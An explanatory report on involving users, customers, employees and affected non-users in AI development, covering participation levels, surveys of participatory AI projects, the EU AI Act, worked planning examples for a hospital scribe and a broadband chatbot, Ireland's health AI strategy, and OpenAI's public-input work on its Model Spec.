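# Involving users, customers and employees in responsible AI, from design to monitoring

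## What participation in AI development means, and who takes part

Participation in AI development means that people outside the usual decision-makers can influence what an AI system does or how an organisation uses it. These people may operate the system, buy it, work alongside it or live with its results. They can take part at any stage, from choosing the problem through design, training (when a model learns from data), testing, release and monitoring to withdrawal. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, separate instrumental reasons for involving them from normative ones. The instrumental reason is that participation should produce a better system, which can mean one closer to what people need or just one more profitable for the designer. The normative reason is that people ought to have a say in a system that affects them, whether or not this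 improves the product.

### An example: a hospital buys a note-taking tool

Many hospitals have adopted ambient AI scribes, which record the conversation between a clinician and a patient and turn it into a draft for the medical record. The clinician then checks the draft. If a hospital buys a scribe for its wards, four parties could influence it at each stage, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Patients | Nurses | Hospital | Developer |
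|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Say whether they want recording at all | Say which paperwork costs them most time | Decides whether to buy a scribe or spend the money on staff | Decides which product to build |
| Design | Say what a consent notice must explain | Say what a nursing note must contain | Negotiates templates and links to its record system | Decides how the product works |
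| Training | Refuse the use of their recordings, where law or contract allows | Supply corrected notes as examples | Grants or withholds data in the contract | Chooses data and methods |
| Testing | Check the notes of their own visits | Try the tool on ward rounds | Sets the error rate it will accept | Runs tests and fixes faults |
| Release | Decline recording | Leave the tool off, if the hospital permits | Picks the wards and the rules for opting out | Sets defaults and contract terms |
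| Monitoring | Report mistakes in their records | Correct drafts and report patterns | Collects reports and passes them on | Decides what to update |
| Withdrawal | Complain to the hospital or a regulator | Ask for the tool to go | Switches it off | Ends or replaces the product |

Hospitals have assigned these roles in different ways. Stanford Health Care worked with the record-system company Epic and the speech-technology company Nuance to introduce Microsoft's AI scribe, DAX Copilot. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, each attending physician decided for each patient whether to use it, and a section of the note recorded that the patient had received notice. The National University Health System in Singapore built its own scribe, MediVoice. *The MediVoice implementation journey* reports that doctors, nurses and allied health professionals judged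 its accuracy and fit with their work during pilots, and that their feedback shaped successive versions. For *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors tried a scribe in simulated ward rounds, each acting at least once as clinical lead and once as the scribe's operator, and then gave interviews.

A nurse can also do a lot of work on an AI system without influencing it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends part of her shift looking for errors in AI chart summaries and suggesting corrections. She had asked not to work that shift, but after looking all week she found nobody on the staff with the power to override the AI scheduling system. Her corrections may well help the patient, but they count as participation only if somebody can use them to change the system.

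### The groups, and why their interests differ

Five groups recur in any account of who takes part.

- *Users* operate a system directly, whether or not they pay for it. The doctor who starts the recording is a user.
- *Business customers* buy or license a system for their own work. An organisation that uses AI in its work is a *deployer* (here, the hospital), and the organisation that builds the model or system is the *developer*.
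- *Affected non-users* do not operate the system, but its outputs affect them. Patients are in this position, and so are job applicants whom software ranks.
- *Employees of the deployer* work for the organisation that has adopted the system. Many are users. Others, like a nurse whose shifts a program assigns, never touch the controls.
- *Employees of the developer* build, test and sell the system.

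One person can belong to several groups. The nurse who uses a scribe is also an employee of the deployer and an affected non-user of the scheduling software. In Singapore, the health system was both developer and deployer, which shortens the path from a complaint to a repair. It is also not always clear in advance whom a system will affect. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, clinicians pointed out that relatives and consulting colleagues walk in and out of bedside discussions, so a scribe may record people who do not know it is on.

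People's interests diverge because the same system benefits and harms them in different ways. If the scribe saves a doctor ten minutes per patient, the hospital may want to fill the time with another appointment, while the doctor would like to go home when the shift ends. The patient benefits if the doctor looks up from the screen, but also bears the consequences of a wrong dose in the record or a leaked recording. The developer sells one product to many hospitals, so it has little reason to rebuild a template for a single ward. Its staff may know of faults that no customer can see, but they depend on the developer for their salaries. Users and affected non-users can also want opposite things. A recruiter wants a shortlist by noon, while the applicant ranked two-hundredth wants someone to read the application.

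Asking users is therefore no substitute for asking everyone else, though users are usually the easiest to reach. In an interview with Delgado and colleagues about a resource-allocation system, a researcher admitted that the team had started with the people it could easily contact. It left out the groups it most wanted to benefit.

### How much say: Arnstein's ladder

People who take part in a project can have very different degrees of influence over it. The standard scale for this influence comes from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, on residents' role in American urban programmes, which ranks participation on eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are a pretence of participation in which officials set out to educate or cure the participants. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because citizens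 may hear and speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Citizens hold real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

Four working levels of participation are enough for AI projects. An organisation can *inform* people of what it will do, or *consult* them by asking for their views while keeping the decision. It can also *decide jointly* with them, so that neither side settles the question without the other, or let them *decide alone*, which covers the top two rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Joint decisions differ from consultation because people share decision authority, the power to settle a question and not only advise on it.

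These levels apply to particular decisions, and a single project usually involves several of them. Stanford's physicians decided alone whether to record a given conversation, but we can't infer from this who chose the product. Their patients were at the level of information. The Singapore staff gave feedback on a tool whose makers kept control of the changes, which is consultation. The people who ran the consultation said it was useful.

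Delgado and colleagues use a similar four-step scale (consult, include, collaborate, own), but their "collaborate" step includes projects in which participants help create candidate designs for selection. This report counts such projects as consultation if the company makes the selection.

Delgado and colleagues decline to say that a higher level of participation is always better, and their interviews give some reasons for caution. One practitioner objected that full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Another said that community members cannot weigh design choices until someone has explained the likely effects. These objections are stronger against asking everybody about everything than against giving people authority over a few decisions that matter a lot to them, such as whether a microphone is on during an examination.

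### From Scandinavian workplaces to participatory AI

Participatory design began as a movement for democracy at work. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, trace it to Scandinavia, where from the 1970s trade unions worked with computer scientists so that members could bargain over the systems their employers were installing. The aim was to even out power between a system's designers and the people who had to work with it.

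User-centred design, the most common process in industry today, has a narrower purpose. Designers consult end users to learn what they need and again to evaluate a design, but make the choices themselves. Agile software development added short, repeated cycles, in which teams deliver working software and adjust after each one. The 2001 manifesto that named the movement put customer collaboration above contract negotiation, though "customer" here often means whoever pays for the software, who may never use it. MediVoice's developers used a similar cycle, Plan–Do–Study–Act, in which a team plans a change, tries it, studies the result and acts on it.

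Participatory AI applies these traditions to machine learning, where they fit awkwardly. A union member in a workshop could handle a mock-up of a new machine, but a model's behaviour comes from a mathematical optimisation that participants cannot follow and engineers often cannot explain. Retraining can also change the system after the participants' involvement has ended. Scale is another difficulty, because very large numbers of people may "participate" merely by supplying data, some without knowing it.

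Mushkani and colleagues propose to address these problems by sharing decisions throughout the life cycle and giving the community concerned veto rights. Their process has five phases: co-framing, co-design, co-implementation, co-deployment and co-maintenance. They based the proposal on a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal with twenty people, nine of them researchers. The workshops did not test whether the process works, but one participant said monthly meetings could continue only if the budget paid for childcare and travel.

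### What two surveys of projects found

Delgado and colleagues studied what people who used the word "participatory" had actually done. They collected 80 research papers, mostly by searching computing conferences, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Each paper described the design of an AI system with participatory methods. The results describe research practice up to 2023.

All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 let them influence the model itself, for instance which features it used, what it optimised or where it drew the line between classifications. Eight projects, not necessarily the same ones, involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects, and 3 projects kept community members involved throughout the life cycle. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences or values through methods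 such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 did so only once. One industry interviewee said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours", adding that this was better than nothing.

No project allowed participants to rule out AI altogether, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the sample included only AI projects. The interviews are more informative. Researchers described budgets, deadlines and management targets that left open how an organisation would deploy AI, but seldom whether it would.

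Some teams saved time by using proxies. They asked teachers to speak for children, let design specialists carry messages between participants and engineers, or trained a model on people's stated preferences and had it vote on their behalf. The last method can misrepresent people who change their minds. Many participants in the resource-allocation project had different priorities by the end of the exercise, so a model trained on their early answers would already have been out of date.

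The more recent survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), uses a stricter test. It counts a project as participatory only if the project develops, deploys or maintains an AI system and has a documented mechanism for affected people, community representatives or frontline practitioners to influence decisions about the system. User testing without such influence does not qualify. The test serves partly to prevent participation-washing, the presentation of consultation as shared control when it could not change the decision.

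Mushkani compiled 131 projects from an earlier review of 95 projects by Magaña and Shilton, keyword searches, links between known organisations, and targeted searches in fields such as public algorithm registers. The largest categories were community-led work (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22), and only 6 projects were classed as public consultation. A project could count at more than one stage. Participation was most common in defining the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57), and rare in model training (16) and model development (9).

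In Delgado and colleagues' survey, 8 of 80 projects opened up a system's purpose to participants, compared with 85 of 131 in Mushkani's that involved people in formulating the problem. Most of that gap could come from how the surveys selected projects. Delgado and colleagues included any paper that reported participatory methods, whereas Mushkani included only projects with documented influence, so a high level of influence was a condition of entry. Mushkani also warns against treating the collection as a census, because the searches ran mainly in English and German, and four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the projects.

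Both surveys found that outsiders rarely helped build the model, and this finding is more persuasive because the surveys have opposite biases. Neither is a good guide to what companies do now, though, because only 3 of the 12 people Delgado and colleagues interviewed worked in industry, and Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian projects.

### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, a company's legal duties on AI depend partly on the AI Act, in force since August 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* research note, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities. The Act's term for a developer is "provider". The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, from banned practices, such as social scoring, to minimal risk. "High-risk" uses, which can pose serious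 risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, include software that sorts CVs, manages workers, scores exams or rates borrowers, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and the management of workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

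## Deciding whom to involve, when, and with how much authority

The AI Act encourages "stakeholders' participation" in the design of AI systems but gives companies little help in choosing whom to involve. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) cites the phrase as an example of a requirement too general to follow without more detailed guidance. A company can turn the requirement into a plan in six steps.

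1. List the people whom the system will affect.
2. List the decisions that are still open.
3. Match groups to decisions.
4. Fix how much authority each group has over each decision.
5. Recruit the participants and pay them.
6. Promise them a reply, with a date.

A team that starts at the fifth step has to find questions for its panel, and by then the larger decisions may already have been made.

### What companies do at present

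For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners from commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023, and found that the labs had only scattered experience of public participation. The interviewees thought participation could make AI more beneficial to society, but they described five obstacles. Participation took a lot of money and staff time. Individual teams ran their own projects without connecting them. Some practitioners worried about exploiting participants. Companies had no incentive to be open about what they did. Labs often could not say in what context people would use their technology, so they did not know whom to ask or what to ask about. The projects that went ahead gave participants no decision-making power. Most interviewees were already interested in participation or responsible AI, so the average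 lab employee had probably thought about it less.

Kallina and her co-authors made a broader comparison between the aims of participation in official guidance and what companies do. They first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. They excluded guidance by private companies so that they could compare commercial practice with the aims of people outside it. The documents named five benefits of participation. After studying practice, the researchers estimated how far companies' current methods could deliver each one.

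| Hoped-for benefit | Organisations naming it (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision power towards the people affected | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the social setting in which the system will work | 26 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
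| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, for a limited range of people |

The evidence on practice comes from an online survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Most of the survey answers concerned one particular system the respondent had worked on. In the survey, 58% had involved typical users and 23% had involved outside experts in the field. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Similarly, 11% had involved affected non-users, although 32% thought their system affected such people. Teams that expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. For the public, the gap between 4% and 28% is better evidence than this test, because only about five respondents had involved the public.

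Practitioners' reasons for involving people were mostly commercial. They wanted to understand needs (58%), make the product more usable (48%) or meet customers' expectations (41%). Far fewer (11%) wanted to give the people the system affected a say. Legal requirements motivated only 28%, but those respondents ranked them second among their reasons, which gives some support to the researchers' view that regulation could change practice.

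Most involvement came late, through prototype testing (42%) or usability testing (41%). By then a team can still move a button or reword a message, but it has usually decided what the system is for.

Eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what participants might tell it, and seven saw possible conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the bad publicity. Nearly half of the interviewees said the hard part was getting the company to act on findings it already had.

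These percentages are rough guides, not industry rates. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through their own online networks. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers filtered by related skills and added screening questions. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it, and the interviewees were volunteers from that group. If this biased the results, companies in general probably involve fewer outsiders than the survey suggests.

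Employees who want to go further need support from people who control budgets. *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups. It advises employees to find out what each part of the company hopes to gain, such as a better product or reputation, and to look for common ground. This advice is practical but limited, because some of what participants ask for will cost the company money and bring it nothing, as the conflicts in Kallina's interviews show.

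### Listing the people affected

A team can decide whom to involve by starting with the users and working outwards, or by starting with what might go wrong and asking who would be harmed. The first method is quick and may be enough for a tool with few outside effects, such as a program that formats a company's internal reports. Starting from harms takes longer, but it brings in people who never touch the system and people who use it without knowing. Partnership on AI gives the example of someone talking to a customer-support chatbot without realising that software is deciding whether to pass on the complaint or refuse service.

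Deciding whom to involve is easier when a system has one narrow task, as Partnership on AI notes in its advice on early market studies. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone its customers' products will reach. It can pick a few likely uses, list the people each would reach, and leave the rest to deployers, who know their own staff and customers. But a deployer may assume the developer has already done the work.

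No first list is complete. The cheapest way to improve it is to ask the first few participants who is missing.

### Listing the decisions still open

Participants can influence only what the company has not yet settled. The list of open decisions should therefore begin with the largest, such as whether to use AI at all and what for, then cover data, acceptable errors, opt-outs and the conditions for switching the system off. Beside each decision, the team notes who will make it and by when.

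Companies rarely let intended users or affected non-users help set a system's objective. None of Kallina's ten interviewees had done so, and nearly all said that their own management, or a client's, had imposed the objective. Three had used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

Asking people early helps because a system's purpose is easy to change before anyone has built anything, and participants may point out that the problem does not need AI. But people find it hard to judge a product that does not exist, and Partnership on AI warns that early market studies can have a loose scope and leave unclear how the company will use the answers. It therefore makes sense to ask about the problem first and the product later. For example, people can describe how they now dispute a bill without having to imagine a chatbot. Employers and unions also disagree about what counts as "early".

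Some decisions are no longer open to discussion. If the company has already signed a contract with a developer, for example, it should tell people in the invitation, because those who find out in the third workshop will reasonably feel cheated.

### Matching groups to decisions

A team should involve a group in a decision if the group will bear the consequences or knows something the team does not. Call-centre workers meet both conditions when a company decides which calls a chatbot should take, because their jobs will change and they know which "simple" billing questions turn into long arguments. Customers have less to add about how to organise shifts, but a lot about how long they are willing to wait for a person.

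The method depends on the purpose. Partnership on AI distinguishes five purposes: studying a market, collecting or labelling data, looking for risks and failures, testing the user's experience, and overseeing a system after release. Interviews and focus groups suit market studies, since people can raise issues that nobody thought to ask about. Invited outsiders can attack a prototype to find its failures. A diary study, in which people use a product for some weeks and note what happens, can catch irritations that a one-hour test misses. Oversight needs people who stay involved, such as a community panel that meets regularly.

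Experts and affected people contribute different things. A disability-rights lawyer can tell a company what the law requires, but may never have tried to cancel a contract with a screen reader. Kallina and her colleagues propose separate names for involving each group, "expert involvement" and "participatory development", so that a company cannot present the first as the second.

Who decides the scope of involvement also matters. In the survey, 44% of practitioners said the development team decided it, 35% named top management and 35% the legal department. Only 14% named a person responsible for ethics and 9% a user-experience researcher. Developers should have a say because they know best which parts of the system can still change, but they also have a release date to meet, which may lead them to limit involvement. One check is to let participants alter the plan. Partnership on AI's *Making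 AI Inclusive* includes among its planning questions whether stakeholders can change the stages at which the company involves them.

### Fixing the level of authority

For each group and decision, the company then chooses whether to inform the group, consult it, decide jointly with it or let it decide alone. Groves and her co-authors describe a finer scale for decisions about data, with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Their examples range from a published description of a model to a citizen-led governance board. The finer scale is mainly useful for choosing a method.

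Informing people is enough when the law or a safety requirement leaves no choice. Consulting them is suitable when participants disagree and somebody has to weigh their answers, or when the company alone will be legally liable for the decision. Consultation is also faster, and it is probably adequate for most design details.

Joint decisions are worth the delay when the company has a financial reason to discount what participants say. The manager in Kallina's interviews who cared about risks to vulnerable people only because they could cause bad press had received the findings of a consultation. Better consultation would not have helped, because nothing obliged him to act on the findings. A company can object that participants do not answer to its shareholders or carry its liability, and that a joint decision can end in deadlock. These are reasons to limit shared authority to a few named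 decisions and to agree in advance how to settle conflicts.

People should decide for themselves when a choice mainly concerns them, such as whether a company may train a model on their conversations. This is usually the easiest authority to give, because one person's refusal does not bind anyone else.

### Recruiting participants

*RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of published projects and interviews, found that researchers on AI projects usually start recruitment themselves. They mostly recruit through organisations, social media, websites, advertisements and formal events, and often leave the details out of their papers. They often choose people who will use a system's output to make decisions or who create its data. The study also found that a project's results depend on the relationship between researchers and participants, which is a reason to keep the same participants for longer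 instead of recruiting new ones each time.

An open advertisement is cheap and reaches people the company has never met, but those who answer have time, confidence and usually an opinion. Going through an organisation, such as a tenants' association or a charity, reaches people who would not respond to a company. Partnership on AI recommends this approach and tells companies to look first for the people least likely to be invited. But the organisation's staff then choose who speaks. Working with two or three organisations that have different members reduces this problem.

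Partnership on AI also disputes that a representative sample is always best. The right sample depends on the question. A company needs a sample that resembles its customers to estimate what share of them would accept a chatbot, but to find out whom the chatbot fails, it needs the people most likely to have trouble with it. Suppose 2% of customers use a screen reader. A random sample of 50 will include one of them on average, and has a 36% chance of including none (0.98 to the power of 50). Deliberately recruiting ten screen-reader users is better, although their answers can't be used to estimate averages for all customers.

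Such people can improve a product for everyone. Partnership on AI points out that closed captions help viewers with hearing difficulties and anyone else without reliable sound. It also warns that members of a community disagree with each other, so one blind customer can't speak for all blind customers. It urges companies to include people whom the law criminalises, such as gay people in countries where same-sex relationships are illegal. But a leaked list of participants could put them in prison, so a company that can't guarantee anonymity should work through an organisation they trust or not involve them.

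### Payment and consent

Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* treats all participation as labour that companies should recognise, even when people contribute only their data and have no influence over the system. Its standard is "active consent", which means that the company asks people, lets them opt out, and offers to pay those who take part. *Making AI Inclusive* adds questions to settle beforehand, including how the company will credit participants, whether they might share in later profits, and whether they can withdraw what they gave. A company can delete a recording from a dataset, but it is much harder to remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The consent form should therefore give the date after which withdrawal will no longer affect the model.

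Low pay excludes people who cannot afford to take part, and no pay excludes more of them. *The Equity-Centered Participatory Compensation Model (EPCM)*, a tutorial on paying research participants, warns that very high pay can lead people who badly need money to overlook the risks, so that poorer communities bear more than their share of them. It recommends flexible ways to take part and be paid. Most university ethics boards do not let researchers pay participants different amounts within one study. A company outside that system has more freedom, but unequal fees for the same work will cause resentment unless the reason is plain, such as the cost of a carer or a sign-language interpreter.

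A fair starting point is an hourly rate somewhat above the local living wage, plus travel and childcare costs. Employees need paid working time and someone to cover their usual duties, so that a nurse who attends a design meeting, for example, doesn't leave her colleagues to care for her patients as well as their own.

Partnership on AI presents this guidance as a brainstorming tool and offers no trial showing that projects that follow it do better. It also acknowledges that everyone on the task force behind the guidance works professionally in AI and digital technology and earns more than a living wage, unlike many of the people it wants companies to recruit. The members do work with the communities concerned, though, and most belong to marginalised groups themselves.

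### Promising a reply

Before the first meeting, the company should tell participants when and in what form it will reply to them. A useful reply lists what they asked for, what the company decided on each point, and why. Individual replies suit sensitive matters, while a published list lets other people check the reasons and saves the company from repeating the same reply. The best time to reply is shortly before the decision becomes final, when participants can still point out that the company has misunderstood them.

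The company can reply to participants without agreeing with them. A written reply addresses one of the complaints Partnership on AI describes, that participants feel they have wasted their time when nothing they said appears in the result. It also creates a record, which gives companies a reason to hesitate. Besides delays and leaks, the guidance lists among the risks of engagement the loss of "plausible deniability", since a team that has heard about a harm can no longer say it didn't know. For participants, this loss of deniability is one of the main benefits of a written reply.

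### An example: a customer-service chatbot

Suppose a broadband company with 100 call-centre agents wants a chatbot to answer billing questions, book engineers and handle refunds. It will buy the underlying model from a developer. All figures in its plan are illustrative and based on rates of €30 an hour for agents' working time and €40 an hour for customers' time.

| Stage | Group | Decision | Authority | Illustrative cost |
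|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | 8 elected agents | Which requests the chatbot may handle | Decide jointly with management | 6 hours each: €1,440 |
| Choosing the problem | 16 customers, half of whom avoid online chat | What customers must still be able to do by phone | Consult | 2 hours each: €1,280 |
| Design | 3 charities, working with disabled people, debtors and victims of domestic abuse | How the chatbot checks identity and what it reveals | Consult | €1,000 each: €3,000 |
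| Training | Customers with past chats on file | Whether the company may use their own chats | Decide alone | Notices and consent forms: €2,000 |
| Testing | 40 customers, 15 of whom are disabled or not fluent in the language | Which faults to fix before release | Consult | 1.5 hours each: €2,400 |
| Release | The 8 agents | Whether to go live after a four-week pilot | Decide jointly with management | 4 hours each: €960 |
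| Release | Every customer | Whether to deal with the chatbot or a person | Decide alone | Two extra agents: €80,000 a year |
| Monitoring | Panel of 6 customers and 4 agents | Which faults to repair first | Consult | Four 2-hour meetings: €2,880 a year |
| Withdrawal | The same panel | Whether to suspend a function for up to 14 days | Decide alone | Within the panel's meetings |

A coordinator working for 20 days at €300 a day would add €6,000, bringing the first-year total to €19,960 without the two extra agents. Listening to people is fairly cheap here compared with employing the agents, who cost about four times as much as everything else together. A manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut the agents first, even though they give customers a right to reach a person that they can use every day. Halving the testing group would do less damage, because customers whom the chatbot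 misunderstands need someone to turn to.

The plan includes the charities to help protect people who may never use the chatbot. A man who knows his former partner's date of birth might get the chatbot to reveal her new address. Asking victims directly could expose them, so the company asks a charity that already works with them. The company makes the final decision because it is responsible for protecting the data, but it must give the charity a written reason if it rejects the advice.

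The agents get joint authority over which requests the chatbot handles because they will take the angry calls when it fails, and because management has an interest in automating as many requests as possible. The panel can suspend a function for only fourteen days, which gives the company time to investigate problems such as wrongly refused refunds without letting the panel's ten members close the service permanently.

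Under this plan, the company alone decides whether to have a chatbot, and it should say so in its invitations.

### How selection failed in Ireland's health service

Consulting many organisations does not guarantee including the right ones. In March 2026 Ireland launched AI for Care, its first national strategy for AI in health and social care. The Health Service Executive, which runs the public health service, prepared it with the Department of Health. In October Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the trade union Fórsa, said that 30 organisations had given input to the strategy and that none of them represented workers (The Irish Times, *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit*, 2026). He added that the union did not oppose AI outright.

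In the week of the launch, the unions complained of a lack of proper consultation, called for "co-design" at every step and sought an urgent meeting with the HSE's chief technology officer (The Irish Times, *Health unions say HSE has ‘ploughed ahead’ with AI strategy*, 2026). A ministerial answer in the Irish parliament shows that work on the strategy had recently begun as of April 2025, eleven months before the launch, so there had been time to consult them (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann Debate*, 2025).

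The HSE's chief technology officer says in the Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy* that the HSE developed the strategy with "patients and other stakeholders". Responding to the unions' first complaint, a department spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Healthcare unions express concern over AI policy* acknowledged concerns about staff engagement, praised the HSE's "dialogue" during the strategy's development and welcomed the unions' input on implementation. Neither statement names a workers' organisation that took part. The HSE does not appear to have publicly answered Callinan's October remark.

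Callinan speaks for an interested party, and doctors and nurses may well have contributed as individuals. But a union representative answers to members and can object with less risk to her job than an employee whom management invites. The first and third steps of the procedure would have exposed the gap. Hospital staff are among the main users of the strategy's AI scribes and AI-supported discharge planning, so any list of affected groups would have put them near the top.

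The offer of input on implementation also came after the larger choices had been made. On its web page *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare* (2026), the HSE promises to learn from the experience of patients and staff, and reports that implementation is under way, with AI in medical imaging, a national system to support stroke decisions and more than 30 other projects. The unions can still influence how hospitals introduce these tools, but the HSE has already published its priorities.

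Ireland's health regulator, the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), held a scoping consultation and focus groups and set up a co-production working group for its *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It then opened the draft to six weeks of comments from health staff, patients, families and carers. This allowed a group missing from the earlier rounds to object before the guidance was final, although it does not prove that comments changed the text.

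A draft is less useful if the organisation exaggerates the consultation behind it. In Northern Ireland, the public-sector union NIPSA complained about the government's account of its engagement on a draft AI strategy. "One brief meeting does not amount to meaningful engagement", the union wrote in *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*. It still welcomed the government's acknowledgement that union input would be essential to the final version, and began reviewing the draft.

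## Asking users and the public how a model should behave

Consulting a chatbot's users is harder than sending a trade union a draft AI strategy for comment. There are too many users for a workshop, few have read the rules the model is supposed to follow, and "How should it behave?" is too broad a question to answer usefully. Developers therefore ask people to judge examples or short statements. Staff then derive a rule from the answers and add it to a *behaviour specification*, the developer's written statement of how its model should act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution.

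### From an opinion to a model's behaviour

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot should write campaign speeches. The developer recruits participants and asks them to rank several possible replies to a user's request, or to vote on statements like "The AI should help every candidate equally". Researchers look for answers that most participants share and draft a rule based on them. Staff then review the draft against the law, safety policy and product plans. If they accept it, engineers train the model to follow the rule and test whether it does.

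Meaning can get lost at any of these steps. Someone who ranks a cautious speech first may want the model to be cautious, or may just think that speech is better written, and whoever drafts the rule has to guess which.

Adding a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models fall short of the Model Spec. Training lags behind changes in the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for reasons that fail in new circumstances.

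*SpecEval* (2025) measured how closely 16 models from six developers followed their own developers' guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, since retired from ChatGPT, averaged 79% on OpenAI's specification but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution. These scores measure compliance with different documents, so we can't tell from them which model behaved better. OpenAI's own tests show newer models complying more closely with the Model Spec, although the company notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules.

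### How public input enters the Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec partly so that outsiders can tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or intended. Outsiders can respond through feedback forms or published criticism, and OpenAI sometimes organises a study. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in the major revision of February 2025, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

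OpenAI says public feedback is one of four regular sources of revisions, along with problems that staff find, changes in company policy, and new products or abilities. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. The public is consulted but does not vote on that text.

Each rule in the Model Spec also has one of five authority levels. *Root* rules apply in every conversation, and nobody can override them. OpenAI can vary *System* rules for a particular product, but users and business customers cannot. Business customers, whom the Model Spec calls "developers", can override *Developer* rules. Users can override *User* rules by asking explicitly. The model can depart from *Guideline* rules, on matters such as tone, when the context hints that it should.

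OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) warns that the higher the level of a rule, the less likely the company is to adopt a public proposal about it. The public therefore has most influence over settings that people can already change, and least over rules that nobody can override. OpenAI has a reason to be careful with the top-level rules, because users can't correct a mistake in them, but that is also why public input on those rules would be worth most.

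In its latest revision, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, while business customers and users direct the model within them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. Questions on which the public splits would be a good source of harder examples.

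### OpenAI's exercise of August 2025

OpenAI described its August 2025 exercise as a first attempt to test the whole process, from collecting preferences to proposing changes to the Spec. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Participants judged examples and did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI selected artificial prompts for which the best response is a matter of opinion. It generated three responses to each prompt to cover a realistic range of views and took a fourth from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked the four responses, explained the ranking, scored a ready-made list of criteria and wrote their own.

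Participants had not read the Model Spec, so their rankings alone couldn't show whether they agreed with it. OpenAI therefore built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four responses according to the Spec. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before answering. When OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

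The ranker is a weak point, as OpenAI acknowledges. One sentence in the Spec told the model to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Different models could interpret that sentence differently, and so rank the responses differently. The ranker had also already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the 80% agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec. A simple check would be to have the same model rank the responses without the Spec and see how far agreement falls.

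OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording for the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied cases where participants and the ranker differed and proposed changes. It reran the ranker with each proposal and kept those that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. The model worked either on large batches of conversations, which can reveal broad patterns, or on one conversation at a time, which allows closer attention to subtle points. Both settings produced much the same proposals.

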